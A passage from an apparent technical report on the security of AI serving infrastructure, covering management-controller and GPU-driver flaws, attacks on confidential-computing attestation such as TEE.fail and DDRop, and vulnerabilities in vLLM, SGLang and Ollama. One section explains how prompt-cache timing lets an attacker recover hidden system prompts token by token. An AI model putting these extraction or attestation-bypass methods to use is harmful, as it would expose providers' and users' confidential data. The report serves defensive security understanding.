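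|---|---|---|---|
| On the public internet | 125,430 | 2.0% | 22.9% |
| Inside company networks | 130,448 | 8.3% | 29.2% |

Both counts covered the same devices. An owner who had checked them for every published flaw would have missed most of the exposure. The public figure is also somewhat low, because Moore left decoys in the total, and they made up more than a fifth of the devices that answered.

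An AI company can reduce this risk without knowing about any particular flaw. Moore advises putting each controller on its own isolated network, switching IPMI off where possible and closing the channel from the server's operating system to the controller. The last step matters most for a provider that rents out whole machines, since the customer controls that operating system.

### NVIDIA's driver flaws of 2026

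NVIDIA published fixes for 14 driver vulnerabilities in May 2026. The worst scored 8.8. TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* reports that it let a program keep using a piece of memory after releasing it, when other data may already be there. PCGamesN's *Your Nvidia drivers could be insecure, and you should update now* lists another gap between a check and a use among the remaining flaws, this time inside the driver.

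These notices give an owner little besides a version number to install. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24190*, the official record of one of the May flaws, describes how a user could gain improper access to GPU resources through the part of the driver that runs in the kernel. The listed consequences range from a crash to running an attacker's code. An owner cannot tell from this record whether a particular set-up was exposed or whether someone had already used the flaw.

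On 30 September NVIDIA disclosed 114 more vulnerabilities. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) counts 98 in the display driver, including its kernel layer and firmware, and 63 of these were high severity. Many came from ordinary programming mistakes, such as reading or writing outside the intended memory or letting a number grow too large for its format. The larger total is poor evidence that the driver had become worse since May, because people may simply have searched harder.

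The other 16 flaws were in vGPU, NVIDIA's software for sharing a GPU among virtual machines. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026) gives the worst of them, CVE-2026-47574, a score of 9.9. This flaw is in the Linux version of the vGPU manager, the privileged host program that gives each virtual machine its share of the GPU.

Owners also have to find these notices. In *Security Bulletin*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, an owner of a DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI work, said they had learned of a flaw in the machine by chance while browsing support pages. NVIDIA replied that it does not automatically repost its security bulletins in the forum. In August, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026) told DGX Spark owners to update again.

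### Signatures, open code and partitions

**Signed firmware** stops a device from running code that its maker did not approve, provided that the device checks the signature correctly. Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* describes how a crafted firmware image could pass the check on some of the company's management controllers by including an altered table that redirected the checking program. This is another case of privileged code trusting its input, since the checking program relied on a table in the image it was checking. Moore found simpler flaws in other controllers. One controller calculated a checksum for a configuration file and then ignored the result, and another read its signature-checking key from a file that an attacker could replace.

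Firmware can pass a sound signature check and still contain flaws. The maker's signature also remains valid on old versions with known flaws, so a device needs a separate rule against installing them.

**Open-source drivers** let outsiders confirm fixes and look for mistakes, as Wiz did in the container toolkit's code. But flaws can remain in public code for years. The toolkit had been vulnerable since version 1.0.0. Moore's survey also found serious flaws in OpenBMC, an open-source management firmware, and TechSpot reports that NVIDIA systems derived from it were affected too. An open driver also shows only which commands it sends to the GPU's closed firmware, so readers can't see what the firmware does with them.

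Hardware partitioning depends on a privileged program to set up and enforce the division. A flaw in that program can break the separation even if the circuits work correctly, which is why a critical flaw in the vGPU manager is so serious. Wiz rightly recommends virtual machines as a stronger barrier than containers. A virtual machine with a dedicated GPU also avoids the sharing software, though it still depends on the IOMMU and the host's firmware.

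In 2019 Eclypsium showed that a customer renting an entire server from a cloud provider could leave malicious firmware in the server's management controller, where it would remain when the next customer took over the machine. Wiping the disks between customers would not remove it, so the provider also has to restore the controller's firmware from a trusted copy.

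## Encrypted computing and signed proofs of hardware state

Someone who rents a GPU server normally has to trust the provider, whose staff control the operating system, the firmware and the management controller. Confidential computing is meant to remove most of the need for that trust. The customer's software runs in a trusted execution environment, a hardware-protected area meant to keep data safe even from the machine's operator. The hardware also signs a report on its state, which the customer can check before sending any secrets. An attacker who takes over the host through a container flaw or a management controller should still be unable to read a customer's prompts or a company's model weights.

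On the CPU, the protected area is a confidential virtual machine. Intel's version is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a temporary key that the host's software never receives. NVIDIA extended this protection to its GPUs with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but the H100 depends on TDX or SEV-SNP to secure the rest of the system, according to the survey *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026).

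### From a fused key to a signed report

Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, reconstructed how an H100 enters its confidential mode:

1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into the GPU and issues a certificate for it. Only one of the GPU's security processors can read the key.
2. When the GPU starts, its internal processors boot in a fixed order. Each piece of firmware runs only after an earlier stage has checked NVIDIA's signature on it.
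3. The NVIDIA driver inside the confidential virtual machine agrees on a shared secret with the GPU. The two sides derive 44 keys from it, each for a particular kind of traffic.
4. A firewall in the GPU blocks the host from the protected part of the GPU's memory and from most of its control registers.
5. The GPU produces a report with 64 records, which include hashes of its firmware and configuration. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. The GPU signs the report with a key derived from its fused secret and its firmware measurements.
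6. If the report passes the customer's checks, the customer can switch the GPU to its ready state and send it work.

For the checks in the last step, the customer's software follows a chain of five certificates from the GPU's signing key to NVIDIA's root certificate, using its own copy of the root in case someone has tampered with the driver. It queries an NVIDIA server to see whether the company has revoked any of them. It then downloads NVIDIA's signed list of permitted hashes for that driver and firmware, and compares the list with the report.

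Even after work begins, the GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory. The driver encrypts the data and places it in a buffer that the host can also read. The GPU copies the data from there and decrypts it into protected memory. Results return the same way. A counter that advances with each message prevents the host from replaying an old one.

### What the report proves

A valid report proves that a set of measurements was signed with a key certified by NVIDIA and matches NVIDIA's list. If the key is still secret, the signer was a genuine NVIDIA GPU running approved firmware. A second report, from the CPU, covers the virtual machine.

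A matching hash, like a signature on firmware, does not rule out undiscovered flaws. NVIDIA supplies the key, the certificates and the list of permitted values, so the customer is checking NVIDIA's product against NVIDIA's own description and has to trust that description. *PAL\*M* (2026), a scheme for proving properties of large generative models, explicitly assumes that the H100's hardware is trustworthy and that Intel built TDX correctly.

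According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, attestation typically happens once, at start-up, so it adds no delay to later requests. Confidential computing does not guarantee availability, since whoever controls the host can always switch the machine off.

### Six paths between CPU and GPU

Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct the design before they could assess it, because NVIDIA's public overviews were too sparse and its patents used abstract language meant to cover many possible designs. They compared the patents with what they could observe. They added logging to the open-source kernel drivers and loaded a modified encryption library beneath the closed CUDA software to see which keys it requested. They also read the shared buffers from the host, as an attacker would.

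The researchers first tested the firewall by reading all of the roughly 4.2 million positions in the 16 MB window through which the host reaches the GPU's registers. With confidential mode off, 7.94% returned a non-zero value. With it on, only 1,042 did, or about 0.02%. NVIDIA has published no description of what each register does, so the researchers could not tell whether these 1,042 were harmless and asked NVIDIA to explain them.

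They then examined six paths that data takes between the virtual machine and the GPU.

| Path | Protection they found | What remained exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Driver commands to the GPU System Processor | Encrypted commands and replies | Headers and queue positions, which an attacker could alter to reorder, repeat or drop commands |
| Memory transfers through the same processor | Encrypted data | Timing that hints at the size of large transfers |
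| Reports of memory faults | Encrypted reports | The fact that a new fault has occurred |
| Unified memory, a shared address space for CPU and GPU | Encryption for most of the work | Queue and completion signals of the channel that sets up the others |
| Wiping of freed memory | Signed commands | The commands themselves and the signals that a wipe has finished |
| CUDA programs and their data | Unknown | Unknown |

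The researchers did not obtain any user's data through any of this. An attacker could learn something about what the GPU was doing and might interfere with the order of its work. The exposed signal that marks the end of memory wiping is more worrying in principle, because a false signal could lead the driver to treat memory as clean before wiping has finished, but the researchers did not demonstrate such an attack.

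The last row matters most to an AI company, because prompts, model weights and program code all take that path. The researchers saw the CUDA software fetch encryption keys for this path, but the software is closed-source, so they could only reason about how it should use the keys.

The researchers reported all their findings to NVIDIA's product security team, but the paper includes no reply from the company. According to the paper, wiping commands used to share a signing key with other work, but in newer drivers they have two keys of their own. One is an encryption key that the driver does not yet use, so NVIDIA may be planning to encrypt the commands as well.

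### Newer chips and the cost in speed

The study used a single H100, but large models need several GPUs, which exchange data over NVIDIA's NVLink connections. Hopper systems do not encrypt this traffic. NVIDIA's solution was to assign each group of connected GPUs to a single customer and treat the links as private. The later Blackwell generation encrypts NVLink traffic among up to eight GPUs.

Encryption also allows customers to share the links. On servers with the Blackwell B300, a provider can divide the GPUs among customers in groups of one, two, four or eight, all connected through the same switches. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) found that these customers can check the CPU's evidence, the GPU's mode and the apparent health of the links, but not the program that manages the switches, its configuration or the routes it has set. They therefore have to trust that the GPUs are divided correctly,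 although encryption should keep any misrouted data unreadable.

The H100's unencrypted memory relies for protection on the firewall and on its position inside the chip's package, since an attacker trying to reach it would risk destroying the chip. Gu and colleagues describe Blackwell changes to the connections, but none to this memory. One change would let the GPU read a virtual machine's private memory directly, without the shared buffer, though neither generation could do this as of version 590 of NVIDIA's driver. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes data in a Blackwell GPU's memory as protected, but access control alone could provide that protection, without encryption.

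This encryption takes time. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tested two language models on a rented single-GPU server.

| Model | Tokens per second, normal | Tokens per second, confidential | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1,459 | 1,239 | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 994 | 820 | 17.5% |

The paper gives the gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the slower figure. It also reports that users waited 22% and 28% longer for the first token, but those numbers come from overloaded servers. The Mistral test sent ten requests a second to a machine that, in another of the study's tests, completed about 1.5 a second. Requests therefore spent minutes in a queue, and most of the extra wait probably came from the queue moving more slowly.

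NVIDIA reports that confidential inference on Blackwell reaches up to 98% of normal speed. The two results are compatible, since NVIDIA used newer chips and software tuned for confidential mode, and "up to" describes the best case. The slowdown depends on the workload. Confidential mode makes each piece of work take longer to start and slows transfers between CPU and GPU, so a server that does a lot of computation per transfer loses little speed.

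### Secrets in repeated ciphertext

In October 2025 a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private company broke the attestation that these systems depend on. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, showed that someone with access to a server can place a small circuit board between a memory module and its slot and record the encrypted data that passes through. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but the team built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. The attacker also needs control of the operating system, which the operator of a server already has.

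The recordings are useful because the memory encryption is deterministic. If K is the encryption key, a the memory address and P the data, the processor stores

C = E(K, a, P).

Nothing in this formula changes with time, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext.

Suppose a program processes the secret number 45, or 101101 in binary, two bits at a time. For each pair of bits, it copies one of four public values to a fixed address. An observer has already learned which ciphertext each value produces there: Q for 00, R for 01, S for 10 and T for 11. If the observer then sees S, T and R in that order, they can tell that the secret is 10, 11, 01 without decrypting anything.

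Programs that sign messages often process their secret keys in small groups of bits like this. By observing a single signing operation, the researchers extracted a key used to authenticate reports from a fully updated Intel processor. With the key, they could sign a TDX report about any software on any machine, and Intel's checks would accept it at the highest level of trust.

Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, explains that a GPU's attestation report is not tied to a particular virtual machine. The researchers could therefore present a genuine report from a GPU in another computer alongside a forged Intel report, without breaking NVIDIA's chip. They tried this on a chatbot interface and a programming notebook, both built with a toolkit for confidential applications. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any protection.

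Intel used stronger encryption in its early protected areas, which covered at most a few hundred megabytes. Mixing in a fresh random value at every write would hide repetition, but the overhead becomes large when a server has to encrypt a terabyte or more. Intel told the researchers that a microcode update cannot change the encryption engine in existing chips. Programmers can protect sensitive data by adding a counter with a random starting value to each encrypted block. The researchers suggest a 64-bit counter in each 128-bit block, which doubles the space the data takes up.

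### Physical access and the makers' promises

Intel and AMD both said the attack was outside the scope of their products. Intel's notice *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats its earlier position on physical attacks of this type, and a spokesman told Goodin that full protection would add significantly to the cost of ownership. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation. NVIDIA said that physical controls, together with "trust controls such as those provided by Intel TDX", reduce the risk to GPUs, but the researchers had just forged TDX's attestation.

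Companies often promise more in their public descriptions of the products. Goodin found that NVIDIA claimed protection against cloud providers and "anyone with physical access to the servers". Meta made a similar claim, and Anthropic wrote that such an enclave "includes protections against physical attacks". The makers and many of their customers also promote the technology for servers at remote sites, where physical access is a leading threat. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objected that physical access is the threat secure enclaves are supposed to protect against. Even specialists have read the promise broadly. Gu and colleagues assumed an attacker who might have physical access to the host, and excluded only sophisticated attacks such as opening the chip's package.

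The exclusion is reasonable for a customer of a large cloud company who worries about hackers or other customers. The *TEE.fail* attack requires installing hardware inside a guarded building, which is hard to do unnoticed. The exclusion is much less reasonable when the operator is the suspected attacker, or when anyone may add a server to a network by presenting a valid report. Some blockchain services let servers join this way, and the researchers demonstrated their attack on copies of several of them.

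The report does not help a customer tell these cases apart. Daniel Genkin, one of the researchers, told Goodin that a user cannot verify whether a server is in a reputable facility or in an attacker's basement. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, gives the example of Google, which publishes the start-up firmware for its confidential virtual machines. Someone could run that firmware at home on a TDX processor and get a report that looks just like one from Google's data centre, because Google adds no signature of its own to show where the machine is.

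### A forged signature on AMD's microcode

*TEE.fail* extracts a key from a processor that works as designed. CVE-2024-56161, by contrast, was a flaw in how AMD's processors verify microcode. The chips are supposed to accept new microcode only if AMD has signed it, but Google researchers found in 2024 that they could make a chip accept their own.

A signature normally covers a hash of the data, so it is secure only if nobody can find different data with the same hash. AMD computed the hash with CMAC, a function designed for two parties who share a secret key. Anyone who knows the key can change part of the data and adjust another part to keep the hash the same.

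A simplified hash shows the weakness. It starts at 0, and for each digit of a message, it adds the digit, multiplies by a secret key of 3 and keeps only the last digit of the result. For the message 4, 2, the first step gives 4 × 3 = 12, which becomes 2, and the second gives (2 + 2) × 3 = 12, so the hash is 2. Replacing the 4 with a 7 changes the first step to 7 × 3 = 21, which becomes 1. Someone who knows the key can work out that the second digit must now be 3, because (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 also ends in 2. The messages 4, 2 and 7, 3 then have the same hash, so a signature for the first is also valid for the second. CMAC uses encryption instead of multiplication, but someone with the key can make the same kind of correction.

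Every chip needed the key to check signatures, so extracting it from one chip was enough to attack all the others that used it. The key was already public. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) quotes Google's explanation that an old Zen 1 chip used the example key from a US government publication about CMAC. AMD kept using that key until at least the Zen 4 generation. With it, Google could forge a public key that a chip would accept as AMD's and a microcode patch with a valid signature.

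Microcode controls how the processor carries out instructions, so no software running above it can compensate for a malicious version. AMD acknowledged that a local administrator could use the flaw to compromise the confidentiality and integrity of a virtual machine protected by SEV-SNP. SEV-SNP is meant to protect virtual machines from host administrators, among others.

The repair replaces CMAC with a secure hash function and updates the chip's security processor, so the new check is in place before the main cores can load any microcode. Customers can use the attestation report to confirm that a server has the fix. Ubuntu tracks the underlying fault under a second number, CVE-2024-36347, and warns that its microcode package does not fully resolve it. Owners also need a BIOS update from the machine's maker. AMD published its notice in February 2025 and added the Zen 5 generation to the affected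 products two months later.

### Attacks and repairs in 2026

In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed an attack on SEV-SNP that needs no physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes how the attack exploits the routing of memory traffic inside the chip. The motherboard firmware is supposed to lock the routing settings while the server starts, but a malicious version can leave them open. The host can then divert the writes that the security processor makes to set up the table controlling access to each page of memory. The writes disappear, but the processor still reports that SEV-SNP started successfully.

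A host that controlled the table could read and change a confidential virtual machine's memory and forge attestation reports. The attack worked every time on the Zen 5 server chips the team tested. AMD's threat model treats motherboard firmware as untrusted, so the product was meant to protect against this attack. AMD assigned the vulnerability the identifier CVE-2025-54510 and released firmware updates for three generations of chips.

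*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), published in September, describes a physical attack using a board that makes a memory module ignore selected writes without alerting the processor. The old data stays in memory and still decrypts correctly, because the encryption keeps data confidential but does not check whether it is current, a property called freshness. On Intel's TDX, the researchers used stale data to switch a protected virtual machine into debug mode and to forge its reports. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the board costs under $200 and that the attack has a more limited effect on AMD's chips. Intel and AMD called physical attacks out of scope, as they had after *TEE.fail*, and a simple software patch cannot add the missing freshness check.

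Another weakness is in how customers connect to protected machines. They often combine attestation with TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic, to ensure their encrypted connection ends inside the protected area. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports that a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection. None prevented an attacker from relaying a genuine machine's report while the customer's data went to a compromised one. The GPU report in *TEE.fail* was likewise authentic but described a different machine. The systems affected by the connection flaw include the one Meta uses for AI features in WhatsApp.

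Several proposed fixes would add evidence of where a machine is and who controls it. Some blockchain services now accept only processors on an approved list. Intel has published a format for data-centre operators to sign a statement that they control a particular processor, though *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* noted that the tools to use it had not yet appeared. A customer could use this signature to reject a server in someone's basement, but would again have to trust the operator to keep intruders away from the hardware. Goodin points out that a government might also order the operator to carry out the attack.

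## Flaws in model-serving software

In November 2026 an attacker broke into an inference server run by NEAR AI, which offers confidential access to language models. According to The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026), the attacker exploited a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program serving the model. On 8 November they could have read customers' requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode. They also downloaded account details for about 100 users from an internal system. By NEAR AI's account, the confidential hardware worked as intended, but the attacker's code ran inside the protected area, where prompts have to be readable.

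An inference server loads a model, reads users' requests, groups them into batches, keeps a cache of earlier computation, and passes data between processes and machines. Researchers have found serious flaws in each of these steps. Most arise because developers trusted input based on its source, such as a model file or another process of the same server.

### Model files that contain programs

A large model's files contain numerical weights and instructions for using them, and some of these instructions are small programs. Reading the weights takes up most of the loading time. *Fast Engine Recovery* (2026), from LMSYS, the organisation behind SGLang, timed the start-up of a trillion-parameter model on eight H20 GPUs. Reading the weights from disk took about 495 seconds, or 94% of the total.

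One source of flaws is the chat template. A language model receives its input as one continuous text, so the server joins the instructions, the user's messages and the earlier replies, separating them with markers in the format the model learned in training. This format differs between models, so each model comes with a template, usually written in the Jinja language. Jinja can evaluate expressions, and unless the programmer chooses its restricted "sandboxed" version, an expression can reach ordinary Python functions.

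SGLang used the unrestricted version in its reranking function, which sorts documents by their relevance to a query. In April 2026 CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published the flaw as CVE-2026-5760. If an operator loaded a malicious model file, the next reranking request would run the attacker's code on the server. A caller would not expect a ranking function to run code from the model file. The maintainers did not respond to CERT/CC before publication, but they merged a fix nine days later, according to Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760*. SGLang has used the sandboxed version since release 0.5.11.

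The fix was already well known. Another package for running models, llama_cpp_python, had the same flaw in 2024, and vLLM's developers patched it in their server in late 2025 (The Hacker News, 2026).

Operators can also be wrong about what a safety setting covers. vLLM's "trust_remote_code" setting is supposed to control whether the server may run Python code that comes with a model. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2015* (2026) describes a model configuration that could make the server fetch code from a second repository and run it even with the setting off. vLLM's developers have since changed the faulty loading code. Another setting lets operators pin a model to a version they have reviewed. However, GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package*, a list of known flaws in vLLM, records that the server could still load some code, image processors and weights from an unpinned version.

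A model file that contains no program can still do harm if it declares a false size. Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer, used the block sizes declared in a model file without checking them against the file's real length. When the declared size was too large, Ollama read past the end of the data into the rest of its own memory and copied what it found into a new model file that the attacker could retrieve. The Hacker News' *Ollama Out-of-Bounds Read Vulnerability Allows Remote Process Memory Leak* (2026) reports that the copied data could include passwords to other services and other users' conversations, and that the flaw probably affected more than 300,000 servers. Ollama's developers fixed it in version 0.17.1.

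### Requests that reach someone else's code

Before a model can process a prompt, the server converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. An option in vLLM lets customers send embeddings instead of text. The embeddings arrive in PyTorch's format for arrays of numbers, which has a "sparse" form that stores only the non-zero numbers and their positions.

For example, a list of eight numbers might arrive as "0.5 at position 2, 1.3 at position 6". To expand it, the server reserves memory for eight numbers, fills it with zeros and writes the two values in their places. If the list contains a value at position 900, a server that does not check positions will write it far outside the reserved memory, over other data. This can crash the server and may let an attacker take control of it.

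PyTorch can check the positions, but since version 2.8.0 it has skipped this check by default. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025), vLLM loaded customers' embeddings without sufficient checks of its own. A reader of vLLM's API reference could not have noticed the decisive change, because it was in PyTorch and the option to send embeddings looked the same with or without the check.

vLLM's developers took three attempts to fix the flaw. They first turned the option off by default, but OSV's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026) called this insufficient because servers that needed the option remained vulnerable. NVD's *CVE-2026-56340* records that vLLM validated the positions from version 0.13.0. vLLM turned on PyTorch's check before loading the embeddings and restored the earlier setting afterwards. But this setting applies to the whole process, and vLLM can load several parts of one request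 at the same time, so it could switch the check off after loading one part while another was still loading. OSV's *CVE-2026-73557* (2026) lists version 0.26.0, from August 2026, as the fix.

Accepting video exposes still more third-party code to attack. vLLM downloads videos from links that users send and decodes them with the media libraries OpenCV and FFmpeg. Their bundled decoder for the JPEG 2000 image format could write past the end of its memory. To run code through such a flaw, an attacker usually needs to know where things are in the program's memory, so operating systems randomise these locations. But when vLLM failed to read an image, it returned an error message containing a memory address. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) explains that the two flaws together let an attacker take over the server by sending a video link. A default installation requires no password, and setting an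 API key did not prevent the attack. Only servers running a video model were affected.

vLLM's developers fixed this in version 0.14.1 and removed the addresses from error messages. However, they did so only in the part of the server that imitates OpenAI's API. GitLab lists a later advisory because error messages in the part that imitates Anthropic's API still contained addresses.

An API reference describes what a request may contain, such as a link to a video, but it seldom names the library that will open the video or the decoders inside that library. To find out, an operator needs a list of every package in the installation, including indirect dependencies, and then has to follow the security notices for all of them. Even vLLM's own documented protection, its API key, could be bypassed because of a flaw in how Starlette, the web framework beneath vLLM, relied on the web server.

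vLLM's reference documentation is sometimes wrong about vLLM's own code. It lists a maximum size for uploaded audio, 25 MB by default, but the server read the whole file into memory before checking its size. A separate limit on the length of audio applied to transcription requests but not to audio sent in a chat. In both cases a customer could exhaust the server's memory despite a limit that the operator believed was in force.

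### Links that the server follows

A server that downloads an image for a customer makes the request from inside its own network, so it can reach addresses that the customer cannot. On many cloud providers, these include the "metadata service", an internal address where a machine can obtain its own credentials. If the server fetches any link it receives, a customer can use it to read from such addresses, an attack called server-side request forgery.

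LMDeploy, another program for serving models, had this flaw in its code for loading images. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-33626*, it fetched any address it was given without checking whether the address was internal. The developers had evidently assumed that image links sent to its API would point to the public web. Version 0.12.3 rejects addresses that are not reachable from the public internet, according to ProjectDiscovery's *CVE-2026-33626*.

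This check is hard to apply everywhere. vLLM's developers added restrictions to their main downloading code in 2025. Then someone found that the code used one library to check the host name in a link and another to fetch it, and that the two read backslashes differently, so a link could pass the check but lead to a different host. GitLab also lists a tool for processing batches of requests that checked nothing, and code for one model that downloaded images by itself and so bypassed all the earlier repairs. Sending all downloads through a single checked route would prevent most of these problems, provided that nobody adding support for a new model writes separate downloading code. A firewall that stops the server from reaching internal addresses works even if someone does.

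### Answers that cross between users

Batching puts several customers' data side by side in the GPU's memory. If the software mixes up positions in the batch, it can send one customer's answer to another. Batch size can also change the last digits of a result, but this does not harm privacy.

GitLab records one such mistake, an integer overflow in one of vLLM's GPU routines. An integer overflow happens when a number becomes too large for the space reserved for it. A three-digit counter, for instance, would show 002 instead of 1,002, and a program using it to find item 1,002 would go to item 2. Consistent with this, the last request in a vLLM batch could receive part or all of the answer to the first. Such a leak can happen without an attacker, and the customer whose answer leaked would see nothing unusual.

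Another routine, which unpacks compressed weights, could also truncate a large number and stop too early. The rest of its output buffer then still held whatever had been in the GPU's memory before, possibly data from other users' requests. LeftoverLocals exposed data in a similar way, but the GPU's maker could fix that by clearing the memory. This flaw has to be fixed in vLLM, by using a wide enough integer type and filling the whole buffer.

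A third mix-up could cause vLLM to rank one customer's documents against another customer's query. For one kind of document ranking, vLLM stored each query under an identifier that the customer could choose. If a second customer sent the same identifier at the same time, their query replaced the first one. The developers had assumed that identifiers were unique, which is safe only when the server generates them.

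Customers also share the engine, the process that runs the model. When the engine used one technique for speeding up generation, any request with a documented API setting that discourages repetition crashed it for everyone.

### What a fast reply reveals

A language model's computation for each token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so when two prompts begin with the same text, the server can process that text once and reuse the result. This is called prefix caching. It saves much computation for AI agents, which resend their growing history at every step. In the AgentX benchmark, built from records of real coding agents, vLLM (2026) reports a median session of 43 turns and a median input of 142,000 tokens. In more than 96% of lookups, the text was already in the cache.

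vLLM divides a prompt into blocks of tokens and caches only full blocks. To recognise a block, it computes a hash from the block's tokens and the hash of the previous block. If t₁, t₂ and so on are the blocks and H is the hash function, then

h₁ = H(t₁) and hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, tᵢ).

Two prompts have the same hash for block 5 only if their first five blocks are identical, apart from the remote chance that different text produces the same hash. Versions of vLLM before 0.11 could not rule out such collisions, so vLLM now uses SHA-256, a standard cryptographic hash.

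*CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) explains that outsiders can detect cache reuse because it saves time. NVIDIA's *Streaming Tokens and Tools* illustrates the difference, though the company was measuring speed, not security. With a 52,000-token prompt on B200 GPUs, the first token of the answer arrived after 168 milliseconds when the cache held the beginning of the prompt, and after 912 milliseconds when a changing line at the start prevented reuse.

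Suppose a law firm begins each request with its client's name and a standard set of instructions, and an attacker using the same server knows the instructions but not the name. The attacker can send a suspected name with the instructions and time the reply. A fast reply means the text is in the cache because somebody recently sent it. The attacker learns only whether that guess matches, and cannot repeat it to make sure, because the first attempt also put the text in the cache.

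With enough guesses, an attacker can also reconstruct text they do not know. tianpan.co's *Prompt Cache as Covert Channel* (2026) summarises a 2024 experiment, *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, in which researchers recovered system prompts, the hidden instructions that a company gives its model, one token at a time. They were right 92.3% of the time and needed an average of 234 queries per token. At that rate, recovering a 500-token system prompt would take about 117,000 queries and leave around 38 tokens wrong. A reader could still understand most of the prompt, but a provider that watches for unusual traffic should notice so many similar requests. On a server that caches only full blocks, the attacker also has to guess a whole block correctly before the timing changes, which is realistic mainly when most of the text is predictable.

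The usual fix is to give each user a separate cache. In vLLM, a request can include a "salt", a value that the server adds to the hash of the first block:

h₁ = H(s, t₁).

Each hash depends on the one before, so changing the salt s changes every hash, and users with different salts never share a block. If 20 customers with different salts use the same long instructions, the server has to process those instructions 20 times. For traffic like AgentX's, the extra work is probably small, since an agent mostly reuses its own history.

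vLLM's documentation describes the salt as optional, and tianpan.co (2026) notes that a default installation does not separate customers at all. Whoever builds a service on vLLM has to assign the salts, and the service's customers cannot see whether this has happened. Even a careful operator could be let down. When OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models called a tool in the middle of an answer, vLLM sent the conversation back to the engine without its salt, as GitLab records. The first turn was private and the later ones went into the common cache. Another advisory describes servers with an add-on cache, LMCache, on which an unsuitable salt crashed the engine, so the privacy feature itself became a way to stop the service.

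### One unsafe line in many servers

A large model runs as many processes, often on several machines, that exchange messages. In 2024 the security company Oligo Security found that Meta's Llama Stack decoded these messages with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. A pickle contains instructions for rebuilding an object, which may include calls to any function, so decoding a pickle from an untrusted sender lets that sender run code on the machine. Python's documentation warns against this, but Llama Stack used a function from the messaging library ZeroMQ that calls pickle internally. Llama Stack also accepted connections without a password.

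Oligo then found nearly the same code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, Modular's Max Server and Microsoft's research project Sarathi-Serve. It named the pattern ShadowMQ. The vulnerable file in SGLang began with a note that its developers had adapted it from vLLM, and Modular had borrowed from both. The Hacker News (2025) traces all of these flaws to Meta's, but Oligo's evidence of direct copying is for the later steps, such as from vLLM to SGLang. Since the unsafe function is part of a popular library, the developers of vLLM or TensorRT-LLM could have used it independently.

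When a project copies a file that contains a security flaw, it copies the flaw too, but security notices and updates for the original don't reach the copy. Someone has to find the flaw again in each project, and each project has to write its own fix. When projects depend on a shared library instead, a security notice for the library reaches its users, and a new version fixes the flaw for all of them.

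Meta switched to JSON and Modular to msgpack, two formats that contain only data, which removes the cause. NVIDIA added a code to each message, computed with a secret key, so the server can reject messages from outsiders. This protection is weaker if an attacker has already taken over a machine that holds the key. In vLLM's old V0 engine, which its maintainers chose not to repair, secondary machines accepted pickles from the primary, and OSV warns that whoever controlled the primary could take over the rest. When Oligo published its findings in November 2025, Sarathi-Serve was still vulnerable and SGLang's repairs were incomplete.

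In February 2026 Igor Stepansky of Orca Security reported two more places where SGLang decoded pickle data from the network. Both were in optional features, one for images and one for splitting a model's work. One of them ignored the setting for which network address to listen on and listened on every address. Stepansky counted more than 20 uses of pickle's decoding function across the project. CERT/CC published further batches of SGLang flaws through the summer.

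| Published | Flaws | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March 2026 | Pickles accepted from the network in two optional features, and from files in a debugging script | Version 0.5.10 |
| 18 May 2026 | Unsafe decoding in two more places; uploads that could overwrite files anywhere the server could write | None at publication |
| 16 July 2026 | Pickles accepted by a backup system for mixture-of-experts models | None at publication |
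| 30 July 2026 | Six flaws, including code execution, leaked API keys and theft of model weights | None at publication |

The first entry is from CERT/CC, whose staff drafted a patch that tried msgpack first and fell back to pickle if that failed, so that older components would keep working. The fallback made the repair only partial, because an attacker could still send a pickle. The patch was useful anyway because it also made the feature listen only on the local machine by default.

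In May, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) described a different connection in the same image feature that was open to the network by default. One of the six flaws in CERT/CC's note of 30 July was in a filter that SGLang's developers had written to make pickle safer. The filter blocked an incomplete list of dangerous functions. Another flaw let anyone make a server send out all its model weights if the operator had not set an API key.

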